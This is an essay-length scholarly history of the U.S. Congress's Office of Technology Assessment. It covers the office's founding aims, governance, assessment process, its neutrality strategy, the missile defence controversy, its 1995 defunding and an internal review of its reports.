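# Scholarly Assessments of the Office of Technology Assessment's Record and Influence

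## What the office was and how it came to serve congressional committees

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the United States Congress that studied science and technology for legislators. Congress created it by statute in 1972, and it operated from 1974 until September 1995, when it closed because Congress had ended its funding. It practised technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely good and bad effects in order to inform public decisions. OTA was one of four support agencies, bodies that work for Congress as a whole. The others were the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' requests for information, the Congressional Budget Office, and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which mainly evaluated programmes already under way.

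Scholars and former staff disagree about what the office achieved and why it closed. Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that the office survived by avoiding policy positions, which kept it useful to both parties and to many committees. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office, wrote *Congress's Own Think Tank* (2013) to draw lessons from its record. Jathan Sadowski, in a 2015 critique, judged the office by the standard of participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens deliberate and give their judgments alongside experts and organised interests. They disagree about how far neutrality protected the office, whether its reports changed laws, and whose views its studies included. All these disputes depend on what the office was for, and its founders had two ideas about its purpose.

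### Two founding aims

One idea behind the office was early warning. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House Subcommittee on Science, Research and Development from 1963, worried about the side effects of new technology, especially on the environment. His subcommittee first proposed a mechanism for technology assessment in 1966. When he introduced a bill in April 1970, he told the House that the new body would evaluate existing and developing technologies, weigh their desirable and undesirable consequences, and help government anticipate both. He thought better management of technology would fix most of the problems it had caused.

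The other idea, advice independent of the executive branch, was older. Gregory Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces it to the early 1960s, when federal spending on research was climbing and the scientific advisers worked for the President. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in August 1963 that committees got their expert testimony on a programme from the people who had conceived it and would spend its money. His bill for a congressional science office never reached the floor. A 1964 staff study for Daddario's subcommittee raised the same concern but recommended making better use of existing bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences. Later fights over a supersonic airliner and an antiballistic missile system intensified both concerns, because the executive branch was promoting both technologies.

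Both aims found a place in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, whose text is preserved in *The OTA Legacy*, the electronic archive that the Office of Technology Assessment compiled as it closed. Section 3 defines the office's basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The findings in section 2 state that Congress had no adequate source of independently developed information on those impacts. Kunkle's later encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, describes the combination as an uneasy marriage. The aims are hard to combine because an early-warning body has to choose its own subjects, including ones that no legislator has asked about, while an advisory service for committees waits for their requests.

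### How the second aim displaced the first

Kunkle argues that the second aim prevailed, and that it began to do so before the office existed. At hearings in 1970 Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that nobody could work out the direct and derivative effects of a technology, even in retrospect, and that Congress would do better to make polluters pay a fee. Industry critics called the proposal "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that assessment would regulate nothing and only give Congress information. His reply answered the objection but also shifted the case for the office from managing technology to informing legislators. By that May the sponsors were presenting the bill largely as a way for Congress to hold its own against the executive.

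Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, raised a different concern when the House debated the bill on 8 February 1972. He objected that the committee's report described the office's governing body as "policymaking". John Davis of Georgia, who had taken over the bill after Daddario left the House, immediately conceded that it was an unhappy choice of words. Charles Mosher, the subcommittee's senior Republican and a keen supporter, assured members that the office would exist solely to serve Congress.

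Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, wanted that guarantee written into the bill. As drafted, the bill gave the Technology Assessment Board two senators, two representatives, four public members appointed by the President, the Comptroller General, who headed the General Accounting Office, and the head of the Congressional Research Service. Brooks counted the last six as the President's, although two of them ran agencies that served Congress. Those six would pick the office's director, who would also sit on the Board, giving them seven votes to four. His amendment replaced this membership with five members from each chamber, three from the majority party and two from the minority. The House adopted it and then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, and Republicans voted 79 to 76 against. House and Senate negotiators later settled on six senators and six representatives,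 divided equally by party, with the director as a non-voting member. President Nixon signed the Act on 13 October 1972.

Kunkle infers from this episode that the bill would have failed if its sponsors had not presented it as help for Congress against the executive. That may be right, but the House never voted on the original bill, so we cannot tell from the roll call. The amendment certainly removed every outsider from the body that would approve the office's studies.

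The outsiders sat instead on a new Technology Assessment Advisory Council (the Advisory Council), with ten members from the public plus the Comptroller General and the head of the Congressional Research Service. Under the Act, it was to review the office's activities and findings "upon request by the Board" and had no power to start or stop a study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Daddario himself told a hearing in 1977 that Congress had created the Advisory Council in a hurry and left its role ill-defined.

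At the first joint meeting of the Board and the Advisory Council, in January 1974, Council members began to discuss subjects they thought worth studying, including environmental policy. Mosher, now the Board's vice-chairman, interrupted to remind them that neither body made policy and that Congress would rebel at any sign that the office was making policy. The first item of business became a survey of congressional staff about their legislative priorities.

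OTA's first study was on generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, also ran a health subcommittee, which had heard drug manufacturers and administration experts contradict each other on whether generic alternatives were feasible. He wanted OTA to resolve the argument. The Board was supposed to hear from the Advisory Council before approving any study, but the council's next meeting was a month away. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay ridiculous, and Daddario, by then the office's first director, agreed that the Board need not wait. Kunkle gives weight to this small scheduling decision because the pattern continued, with committee chairmen and Board members choosing the topics and the office consulting outside experts afterwards. Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned as chairman of the Advisory Council in 1975, which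 Kunkle attributes to the council's marginal position.

Daddario stepped down in 1977, a bad year for the office. Erica Goldman recounts in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Kennedy of taking over the agency, that the Republican vice-chairman had left the Board, and that the appropriations committees had given OTA less money. Members of the Board had also placed personal aides in the office.

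Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, tried to revive the early-warning idea. He had the office draw up its own list of priority topics. According to Kunkle's encyclopedia entry, these included uses of technology in space, the effects of technology on productivity, inflation and employment, and several environmental questions. The Act left room for this, since section 3 allowed the director to start assessments in consultation with the Board and section 11 required an annual report that identified areas for future analysis. But members of the Board saw the list as a bid for autonomy, and Peterson left after barely a year.

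It is less clear how much the list contributed to Peterson's departure, since he went on to lead the National Audubon Society and may have had his own reasons to leave. Insiders also remember some successes from his tenure. In a 1994 talk that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) kept in its archive, Blair credited Peterson with two lasting changes: he separated OTA's staff from the staffs of members of Congress and brought strategic planning to the agency's agenda.

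John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took over in 1979 and ran the office until 1993. According to Kunkle, many insiders saw his appointment as OTA's last chance. He ended cost overruns and introduced an annual survey of what committees needed, and under him OTA became a responsive source of information. Around the same time, the Board gave up its part in hiring project staff and choosing advisory panels. Members therefore kept control over which subjects OTA studied but had considerably less say in who studied them, which qualifies Kunkle's picture of tight congressional control.

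Blair also described the outcome more favorably than Kunkle did. He agreed that committees almost totally determined what the office worked on, but he thought the original mandate had survived as part of a broader one, to give committees objective analysis of any policy problem with a scientific or technical component. The two men disagree more about whether a warning given only on request still counts as early warning than about the facts.

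### The steps of a full assessment

OTA's main product was the full assessment, a long, externally reviewed report that usually described policy options for Congress without necessarily recommending any. According to Blair, an assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000, plus indirect costs that were often substantial.

The work began with informal conversations between OTA staff and a committee's members and staff, followed by a formal request. Any committee chairman could make the request, personally or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board and the director could also initiate studies, but in practice most requests came from a chairman and ranking member together, often with the support of more than one committee.

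OTA received more requests than it could handle, so staff screened them by asking whether OTA had the resources, whether it could supply the information effectively, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. Staff put considerable effort into defining the scope, and the director consulted other interested committees before submitting a proposal to the Board. The Board, which met about every six weeks while Congress was in session, decided whether to go ahead and approved the budget.

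After approval, the office assembled an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times. Its members suggested approaches, pointed out sources and perspectives that staff had missed, and criticised drafts. OTA chose members for the range of their views and did not ask them to agree. Blair explained that if a consensus had been available, Congress would probably not have needed the study. OTA remained responsible for the conclusions.

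A project team under an experienced director did the research. It hired contractors to analyse data and write case studies, ran surveys, visited sites and held workshops with other experts. The staff wrote the draft themselves, sent it out for review, often to as many as a hundred people, and then revised it for the director's approval.

The finished report went back to the Board, which voted on whether to release it. Members who voted for release were certifying that OTA had followed its process, considered the relevant interests and obtained outside review, not endorsing the contents. Blair's talk describes a Board member who voted to release a contentious study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair saw no hypocrisy in this, because the member had judged the process as a member of the Board and the options as the representative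 of his constituents.

After the Board authorised release, OTA sent the report to the committees that had requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, then published it. Staff also briefed members and committees and testified at hearings. Critics have long complained that this process was too slow for the pace of legislation.

### Size, output and legal status

OTA produced about 750 documents over its lifetime, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Writers sometimes count them all as reports.

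The Congressional Research Service puts the office's first appropriation, for fiscal year 1974, at $2 million and its highest, for fiscal year 1995, at $21.3 million. The 1995 figure excludes $0.7 million that Congress took back, which probably explains why other accounts give a peak of about $22 million. Adjusted for inflation, the appropriation peaked in fiscal year 1992.

Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 130 in fiscal year 1978 and at 143 from fiscal year 1985 to 1995. Temporary specialists, brought in for particular studies, raised the total to about 200. When OTA closed, 58 per cent of its research staff held doctorates. By its own count, the office also drew nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants each year.

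Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the federal government, and the office closed on 29 September. A final appropriation of $3.6 million paid for an orderly shutdown. Congress left the 1972 Act in place, and in April 2020 the Congressional Research Service stated that the office's legal authority remained in effect, so Congress could reopen it by appropriating money and re-establishing the Board and the Advisory Council. The House had voted $6 million for the office in 2019, but the final appropriations act provided nothing.

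The 1972 Act is very probably still in force as of late 2026, though the evidence is indirect and no office operates under it. Rep. Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), a bill to rename the office and revise its duties, would have amended section 3(a) of the Act, which makes sense only if that section was still law. On 29 October 2026, Takano and four colleagues introduced a successor bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), describes the old agency as defunded and does not mention a repeal. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the earlier revival bills did not advance and that the new one specifies no funding.

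## How neutrality protected the office and why it did not prevent closure

An evenly divided Board did not keep OTA out of party conflict, as the turmoil of 1977 showed. Bimber begins his account of how the office recovered by asking, more generally, when experts who work for politicians take sides.

### Why a legislature rewards neutral experts

Most earlier scholarship on politicised expertise dealt with the executive branch. It suggested that political work leads experts to fit their analysis to a political position, either their employer's or their own. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber (1996) argued that an institution's structure determines how far this happens.

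A White House adviser answers only to the President, who wants analysis that helps him win arguments. An adviser who publishes an even-handed account of a presidential programme gives material to the President's opponents, who cannot protect the adviser's job. The adviser therefore has an incentive to be loyal.

Two chambers, two parties and many committees with overlapping jurisdictions share power in Congress. An agency that serves all of them depends on people who want opposite things. If its analysts back one chairman's bill, they antagonise other members, some of whom vote on the agency's budget or may hold the chair after the next election. The agency is safer if it supplies analysis that every side can use and leaves the choice to the legislators.

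Bimber called this the strategy of neutrality. On his account, the same analysts would behave differently under a single master, whereas a professional norm alone would lead them to avoid taking sides wherever they worked. The strategy requires staff to keep their opinions out of the agency's work, but they can still hold them. Critics often pointed to the liberal politics of OTA's staff, but under this definition the staff's politics cannot settle whether the reports were neutral.

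In 1992, while OTA was still doing well, Bimber completed an MIT thesis on the politics of expertise in Congress, *Institutions and information*. The office's later closure therefore tested ideas he had already formed.

### How OTA came to adopt the strategy

Bimber's evidence begins with the years when OTA was not neutral, or did not appear neutral. *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's 2004 history of the office in The New Atlantis, quotes Bimber's judgment that letting Board members place their own aides at the agency "provided potential for politicization of studies". This practice hurt OTA's reputation among conservatives and among liberals who had no seat on the Board. In 1977 the columnist William Safire predicted a flow of reports showing how right Kennedy was about everything. Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the office, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out.

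The reporter Donald Lambro repeated the accusation in his 1980 book *Fat City*, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. He wrote that many OTA studies dealt with Kennedy's special concerns and that their conclusions were always in line with his views. The claim about subjects is plausible, since the office's first study settled a question that Kennedy's health subcommittee had raised. The claim about conclusions is harder to establish. Board members could influence the choice of a topic without dictating the answer, so testing this claim would require comparing particular reports with Kennedy's stated positions.

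Peterson ended the placements. He told Keiper that one senator had privately threatened to halve OTA's budget, and that he had replied he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. He also explained his early departure more fully to Keiper. His list of priority topics included a study of population growth that discussed contraception, and Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the Board, responded by accusing him of ethical lapses and waste. Peterson said he resigned to remove the antagonism. This is only his account, but it is consistent with Bimber's description of an agency that one well-placed member could seriously threaten.

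Gibbons extended neutrality from staffing to the reports themselves. Blair said in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only OTA's first assessment had made policy recommendations and that the office came to see doing so as a mistake. Physics Today's *Legislation to revive OTA focuses on science advice to Congress* reports that Gibbons called neutrality essential and believed recommendations would have brought the office down. Gibbons's successor, Roger Herdman, kept to the same rule, telling Reppert in *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* that the office's job was to supply data, conclusions and options.

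In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Brookings Institution, a centrist one, reported that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. Both sides also complained, Republicans about reports on industrial policy and Democrats about reports on deregulation. Some legislators found the restraint frustrating. One leading congressman told the *New York Times* that he needed clear strategic advice and was getting a list of options.

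All this is consistent with Bimber's theory, but at the same time OTA also gained an independent staff, brought its costs under control and wrote more of its reports in-house. Researchers cannot separate the effect of neutrality from that of better management by studying the history of one agency.

Bimber's comparison with the other support agencies partly explains why neutrality did not prevent OTA's closure. The Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office served the same fragmented legislature and had the same reasons to avoid taking sides, but Congress had built them more firmly into its routines. The research service alone answered about half a million questions a year from members, whereas no stage of lawmaking required an OTA report. *The Political Economy of Expertise*, a 2019 Cato Unbound essay by the policy analyst Will Rinehart,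 quotes Bimber as writing that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies".

The Congressional Research Service later also used neutrality to protect itself. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* (2026), its managers responded to the cuts of the 1990s by lowering its public profile, and in 2004 they directed staff to adopt "neutrality" when speaking in public. A former analyst recalled that, for a time, managers told staff not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". OTA never went that far. It made no policy recommendations, but it did draw technical conclusions, and in the 1980s some of these concerned a programme that mattered greatly to a Republican president.

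### The missile defence dispute

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. OTA contracted Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT and a future Secretary of Defense, to study part of the plan. In April 1984 it published his background paper on lasers and other directed-energy weapons, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*. Carter (1984) judged a near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither the public nor national policy should count on one.

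The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, saying it contained many errors and false conclusions. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former defence official William Perry. They advised him to let it stand, and he did.

That November, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a detailed attack, *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984). Warner charged that at least one OTA division had "placed the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced and objective analysis". He also accused OTA of exposing classified information, and he gave fairly specific evidence of a lapse in security procedure. Carter and his OTA supervisor showed the draft to an Army official, who told them it contained sensitive material belonging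 to other offices, and according to Warner they never obtained formal clearance. The FBI told Hatch that it could not investigate without a request from the Board or an executive agency involved.

Warner's evidence of bias is weaker. He noted that Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. He also called all three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, but cited a public statement by only one, Townes. On the advisory panel for OTA's next study, he counted about four opponents for every sympathiser. That ratio would show bias only if qualified experts were more evenly divided, and he did not establish that they were.

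Warner's criticism of procedure was stronger. OTA could release background papers without the Board's approval, and this one had no advisory panel. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the Board. Many readers nevertheless took it for OTA's official verdict, and Gibbons encouraged that impression by reading long passages aloud at a Senate hearing. Warner wanted the Board to approve every publication, but he did not want to abolish the office, whose quality controls he rated as highly as those of its sister agencies.

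OTA followed with a full assessment in 1985, which Keiper describes as more balanced, thorough and equivocal, though it still offered the programme's supporters little hope. A third study came out in 1988, with a classified version of about 900 pages. It concluded that the system would at best stop "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the study also found the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in earnest, and that the necessary software was unlikely to be available in the foreseeable future.

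Democrats used the findings to argue for cutting the programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said in 1988 that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving the initiative wrong and dangerous almost since Reagan announced it, and that its work on the subject was distorted. Some of OTA's admirers agreed with him about the effect of that work, if not the motive behind it. Shuger's *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* suggested that OTA might already have stopped the programme.

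Later defenders replied that OTA had answered a technical question. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said in 2016 that the technology clearly would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Blair, who worked at OTA at the time, told Statecraft that the 1984 paper addressed only whether the system would work and that the evidence was fairly clear. Both men were sympathetic to the office. Still, three negative conclusions are not enough to support Helms's charge, because honest analysts would also have reached them if the technology was not ready.

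The dispute supports Bimber's theory in one respect. Carter's paper departed from the strategy of neutrality because it skipped the usual process and came very close to making a recommendation when it stated what should not be the basis of national policy. OTA reacted as one would expect of an agency that depended on both parties. Gibbons promised the Board a careful retrospective review, the office began drafting security procedures with the Pentagon, and the next study went through the full process.

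But the full process did not satisfy the critics either. OTA could decline to recommend a policy, but when a party's policy rested on a technical claim, a finding against that claim did much the same damage as a recommendation against the policy. In March 1984, before Carter's paper came out, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Board's Republican vice-chairman, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan issues.

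OTA stayed open for eleven years after its first missile defence report. Congress gave it $14.84 million for fiscal year 1984 and $15.55 million for 1985, and its funding did not peak in real terms until 1992. Republicans controlled the Senate until January 1987 and could have pressed for cuts. If the missile defence reports contributed to OTA's closure, they did so through resentment that lasted until Republicans controlled both chambers.

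### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. Their platform, the Contract with America, promised to cut House committee staff by a third. A few conservatives had tried and failed to end OTA's funding in 1993, but now the party's leaders wanted an agency to eliminate.

Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, observed that American government agencies are easy to create and hard to abolish because each acquires a constituency that defends it. He argued that Congress chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no such constituency. Closing it let legislators look fiscally responsible without taking on a powerful interest.

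Testimony from the time supports him. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that at an appropriations hearing in April 1995, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's work as good and useful but still urged Congress to abolish the office. He argued that closing it would make eliminating other government functions "far easier" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Fact Sheet*). Vic Fazio, a California Democrat who tried to restore the funding, told Fairbrother (*The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*, 2011) that he also thought the leadership wanted a symbol.

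Blair's explanation overlaps heavily with Bimber's. OTA accounted for about one per cent of the legislative branch's budget, and Blair told Statecraft that closing it allowed Republicans to say they had cut an entire agency. He said OTA lacked a constituency because it served the leaders of standing committees, and when the 1994 election replaced many members and most committee leaders, the newcomers did not know what the office was. He also said OTA was slow, a point Bimber's explanation does not depend on.

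OTA's slowness was a real fault. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee after 1994, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's former staff replied that they worked on long-term problems, which one of them compared to termites in the basement. But slowness is an unconvincing reason for the closure, because the House Appropriations Committee named the National Academy of Sciences as one possible substitute, and according to Keiper the National Academies regularly took longer than OTA.

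The official justification for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work, although he conceded that OTA had done a good job. Members had also worried about duplication when they debated creating the office. The Senate Appropriations Committee undermined the argument in 1995, when it opposed moving OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, the agency most often named as its replacement, because it considered the two agencies' purposes and methods "quite different".

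The committee rejected a rescue plan by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican. He proposed to cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million, eliminate 50 of its 190 jobs and move the rest into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, spoke in favor of the plan, and the House adopted it. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, opposed it, possibly because the research service sits within the Library and might have had to share its budget. The final act left the plan out.

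Other accounts put more weight on resentment. Keiper wrote that many leading Republicans thought OTA used the appearance of scientific objectivity to promote liberal ideas, though they rarely admitted it in public. That makes the motive hard to test. Keiper himself argued that Congress needed something like OTA. Graves and Schuman list anger over missile defence and a perceived left-leaning bias among the leadership's reasons, but rank both far below symbolism. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and got lost in the rush to downsize. He later told the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) that its highly visible work on missile defence had contributed to its troubles.

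Morgan's two remarks can both be true of different people, though they seem to conflict and the second also fits poorly with Bimber's emphasis on low visibility. A few senior Republicans remembered the missile defence reports well and had a reason to let the office go, while most of the new members had never heard of OTA and had no reason to save it.

Gibbons warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". When asked about the remark, Blair agreed that it applied to the present Congress but doubted that it explained the closure in 1995, when committees still had some bipartisan cooperation. The office survived the 1980s, which supports Blair's view that inconvenience was a contributing cause.

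First Branch Forecast offers a more structural explanation, arguing that House leaders had been gaining power at the expense of committees since the 1980s and that the Republican victory accelerated the shift. Because OTA was built to serve committee chairmen, it lost value as they lost power. Curry, in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need*, likewise finds that after 1994 Congress's expert resources became increasingly concentrated in party leaders' offices. This explanation is compatible with Bimber's and Blair's, since it helps explain why OTA's committee allies could not protect it.

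Accounts of the shift to leaders can exaggerate how open Congress was before. In *Information Control*, Curry (2011) counts committee chairs among the leaders who gain power over ordinary members by controlling information. From an ordinary member's point of view, OTA had always worked for someone else. Ripin and Fainberg record complaints that the minority party had poor access to OTA and that the choice of topics was partisan. A balanced report could not fully answer those complaints, because they were about who got to ask the questions.

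### Whether the closure counts against Bimber's theory

Bimber's theory is about how experts behave when they answer to many masters, not whether neutral agencies always survive, so the closure does not refute it. The theory implies that an agency will have fewer enemies if it is neutral, but not that anyone will fight for it when a new majority wants something to cut. The other support agencies also lost staff. First Branch Forecast puts the cuts at both the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office at more than 20 per cent. Those agencies survived because they were larger and Congress used them routinely.

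Rinehart makes a more serious objection in Cato Unbound, arguing that neutrality itself left OTA without a constituency and that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. Kunkle made a related point in 1995, warning that an office that dodged controversy to look unbiased risked becoming invisible. But Rinehart's alternative is hard to picture in practice. An office allied with the Democrats would have been an even more obvious target in 1995, and one allied with the Republicans would have depended on a Democratic House for funding for twenty years. OTA could have built a wider constituency without taking sides, by serving ordinary members as well as chairmen.

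The rescue attempt also suggests that neutrality won OTA some Republican support. In the Senate debate, Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the Board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information," and Houghton's plan could not have passed a Republican House without Republican votes. The support came largely from people who knew the office's work, and there were too few of them to prevent its closure.

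Bimber's reasoning also bears on the period after 1994. If dispersed power rewards neutrality, concentrated power should increase the demand for loyal experts. Some evidence supports this. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* reports that witnesses from six party-aligned think tanks became more common at hearings as witnesses from the congressional agencies became rarer. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) finds that think tanks are now a dominant supplier of policy expertise, especially to Congress, and that their use follows ideological lines. These trends mostly came after the cuts, so they may be more a result of OTA's closure and similar decisions than a cause.

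The Congressional Research Service fits the prediction less well. As leaders gained power, it became more cautious rather than starting to serve the majority's interests. Bimber's theory can explain this, because control of Congress kept changing and a permanent agency had to expect to serve the other party soon. But the theory then has to include how often power changes hands as well as how widely it is spread. Unfortunately for OTA, it had no record of serving a Republican House when Republicans took control.

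## Whether reports shaped laws or mainly informed debate

OTA's influence on legislation is hard to trace because it usually gave Congress several options instead of recommending one. A historian can at least compare a single recommendation with the law Congress passed, but almost any law on a subject OTA had studied would resemble one of its options.

A report had direct influence if it changed a bill, a vote or a provision. Showing this requires evidence about a particular decision, such as a committee report that cites OTA or a sponsor's explanation of why a clause changed. A report had indirect influence if it changed how legislators understood a problem, without a traceable change in a particular law. Indirect influence is probably more common, but it is also easier to claim because few observations could disprove it.

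### Blair's two examples

The main case for OTA's usefulness comes from Blair, the former assistant director, who joined the office in 1983 and ran its energy programme. His 2013 book combines a history of the office with his own recollections and is endorsed by Gibbons, his former director, and Rush Holt, who campaigned to revive the office. Blair has inside knowledge of OTA, but also a personal interest in how it is judged. He described to Statecraft two pieces of OTA's work that he believes affected legislation.

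One was a study of competition in electricity. An independent generator could reach distant customers only if a utility agreed to carry its power, which the industry calls wheeling. Blair recalled that only a handful of utilities wanted more competition, while others warned that the industry would collapse. OTA and its Board saw that the industry was in turmoil, and committees informally encouraged a study. The formal question became whether the electricity system would collapse if Congress deregulated it.

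The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electric Power Wheeling and Dealing* came out of Blair's own programme in 1989. By Blair's summary, it found that more competition was technically workable if Congress went about it carefully. He remembers that John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was particularly grateful because the utilities had been screaming at him.

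Three years later Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to order utilities to carry other companies' wholesale power. This sequence fits Blair's account, but OTA did not originate the policy. The commission had been moving cautiously toward open access since the mid-1980s, with the support of the Reagan and Bush administrations, but lacked the legal authority to require it. Blair does not point to any clause that came from OTA's report. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the report weakened a technical objection that Dingell, as chairman, had to deal with. This influence was indirect but probably valuable to him.

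Blair's other example is the Clean Air Act amendments, which Congress debated in the late 1980s and passed in 1990. After OTA published an assessment, he said, both sides of a committee could ask the agency's staff to model the effects of a bill's provisions, for example on a particular state. Senator Stevens called OTA's employees "shared staff".

This sounds closer to direct influence, since a senator who learns what a provision will cost his state may well try to change it. But Blair names no provision, member or vote, so the claim rests on his memory alone. Other evidence does show that OTA did this sort of work on a substantial scale. An internal review in 1993 mentioned one assessment whose staff had spent as much time analysing bills as writing the report. If such work did change a clause, the record would normally show only an amendment under a member's name, because the staff helped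 both sides in private.

Blair also thinks OTA's influence began before a report came out. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006), he recalled that constant contact with congressional staff throughout the electricity study helped the committees make sense of the other information they were receiving. If he is right, studies that look only at the effects of published reports will understate OTA's influence.

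### OTA's review of its own reports

In September 1992, Gibbons authorised five staff members to assess the policy analysis in OTA's full reports, with $20,000 for contracts and workshops. Their report, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), was an internal document that did not go to the Board for approval. Blair, then acting assistant director, sat on the project's 14-member advisory panel, which was made up mostly of senior OTA staff.

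The team read 18 reports, two from each of OTA's nine programmes. Programme managers had picked them as examples of good policy analysis, so the sample should have made the office look good. Two team members read each report, and one of them interviewed its project director. The team also paid four former congressional staff to judge 12 reports by their own criteria and telephoned 13 current staff. It commissioned essays from five former project directors, interviewed 12 new ones and held a one-day workshop with ten outside experts.

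The review team chose not to judge a report's quality by its effect on legislation, so the review cannot establish whether OTA changed laws. It does show how well the reports suited the people who write laws. Almost everyone consulted thought OTA was the best, or nearly the best, source of policy analysis on technology. The former congressional staff most often wanted reports to be easy to use, objective and timely, and OTA did better on objectivity than on ease of use or timeliness.

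Most current staff had time to read only the summary, and in some reports the team itself could hardly find the findings and options. The average report took about 24 months, the length of a Congress. (Another chapter says 26, and the team warned that OTA's records of when studies started and finished were unreliable.)

The policy options were weaker than the rest of the reports. On a scale of 1 to 5, the team gave the reports an average of 3.8 for explaining the policy problem and 2.8 for presenting solutions. About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of their options, such as estimates of cost, effectiveness or unintended consequences. When asked how they had developed the options, project directors most often mentioned staff brainstorming or the "project director sitting and thinking".

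Of the 13 current staff, four found the analysis of options more useful, four preferred the explanation of the problem, and five wanted both. But almost all current and former staff agreed that OTA had to analyse any options it offered. Someone drafting a bill needs to know what a provision would do. These scores suggest that OTA was better equipped to influence how Congress understood a problem than the text of a law.

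The team also found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports. Most were minor, though one report seemed open to the charge of outright advocacy. The team heard no complaints that OTA consistently favoured either party. However, one workshop participant objected that OTA usually proposed more federal intervention, and only three of the 18 reports included an option for a smaller federal role.

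The figure of seven is less reliable than it looks. The team and the former congressional staff had ten reports in common, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed on only four of the ten, two with lapses and two without, while two readers who each picked five reports at random would agree on an average of five. The team acknowledged that people meant different things by objectivity, and the count probably reflects that confusion as much as it reflects bias.

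### Whether OTA made recommendations

Seven of the 18 reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations, which surprised the team. The team judged that the evidence in three of these reports supported the recommendations well. The other four seemed to reflect the staff's own preferences or left out reasonable alternatives. A former congressional staffer complained that one report's options were really "recommendations hidden under another name".

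This is hard to reconcile with Blair's statement to Statecraft that OTA stopped making recommendations after its first assessment. He acknowledged that readers might infer a recommendation from a report's description of consequences, though he thought OTA had not intended one. Such inferences could explain the implicit cases but not the explicit ones, and the review does not show how many of the seven were explicit.

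Blair also told the House Committee on Science in 2006 that OTA's founding law prohibited recommendations. OTA's own reviewers had called this belief "in-house folklore" thirteen years earlier. They pointed out that the 1972 Act contains no such ban, and they could not find one issued by the Board or any director. Blair's panel had discussed a draft of their report. But elsewhere in the hearing record he wrote that OTA assessments "seldom" offered specific recommendations, which fits the review better.

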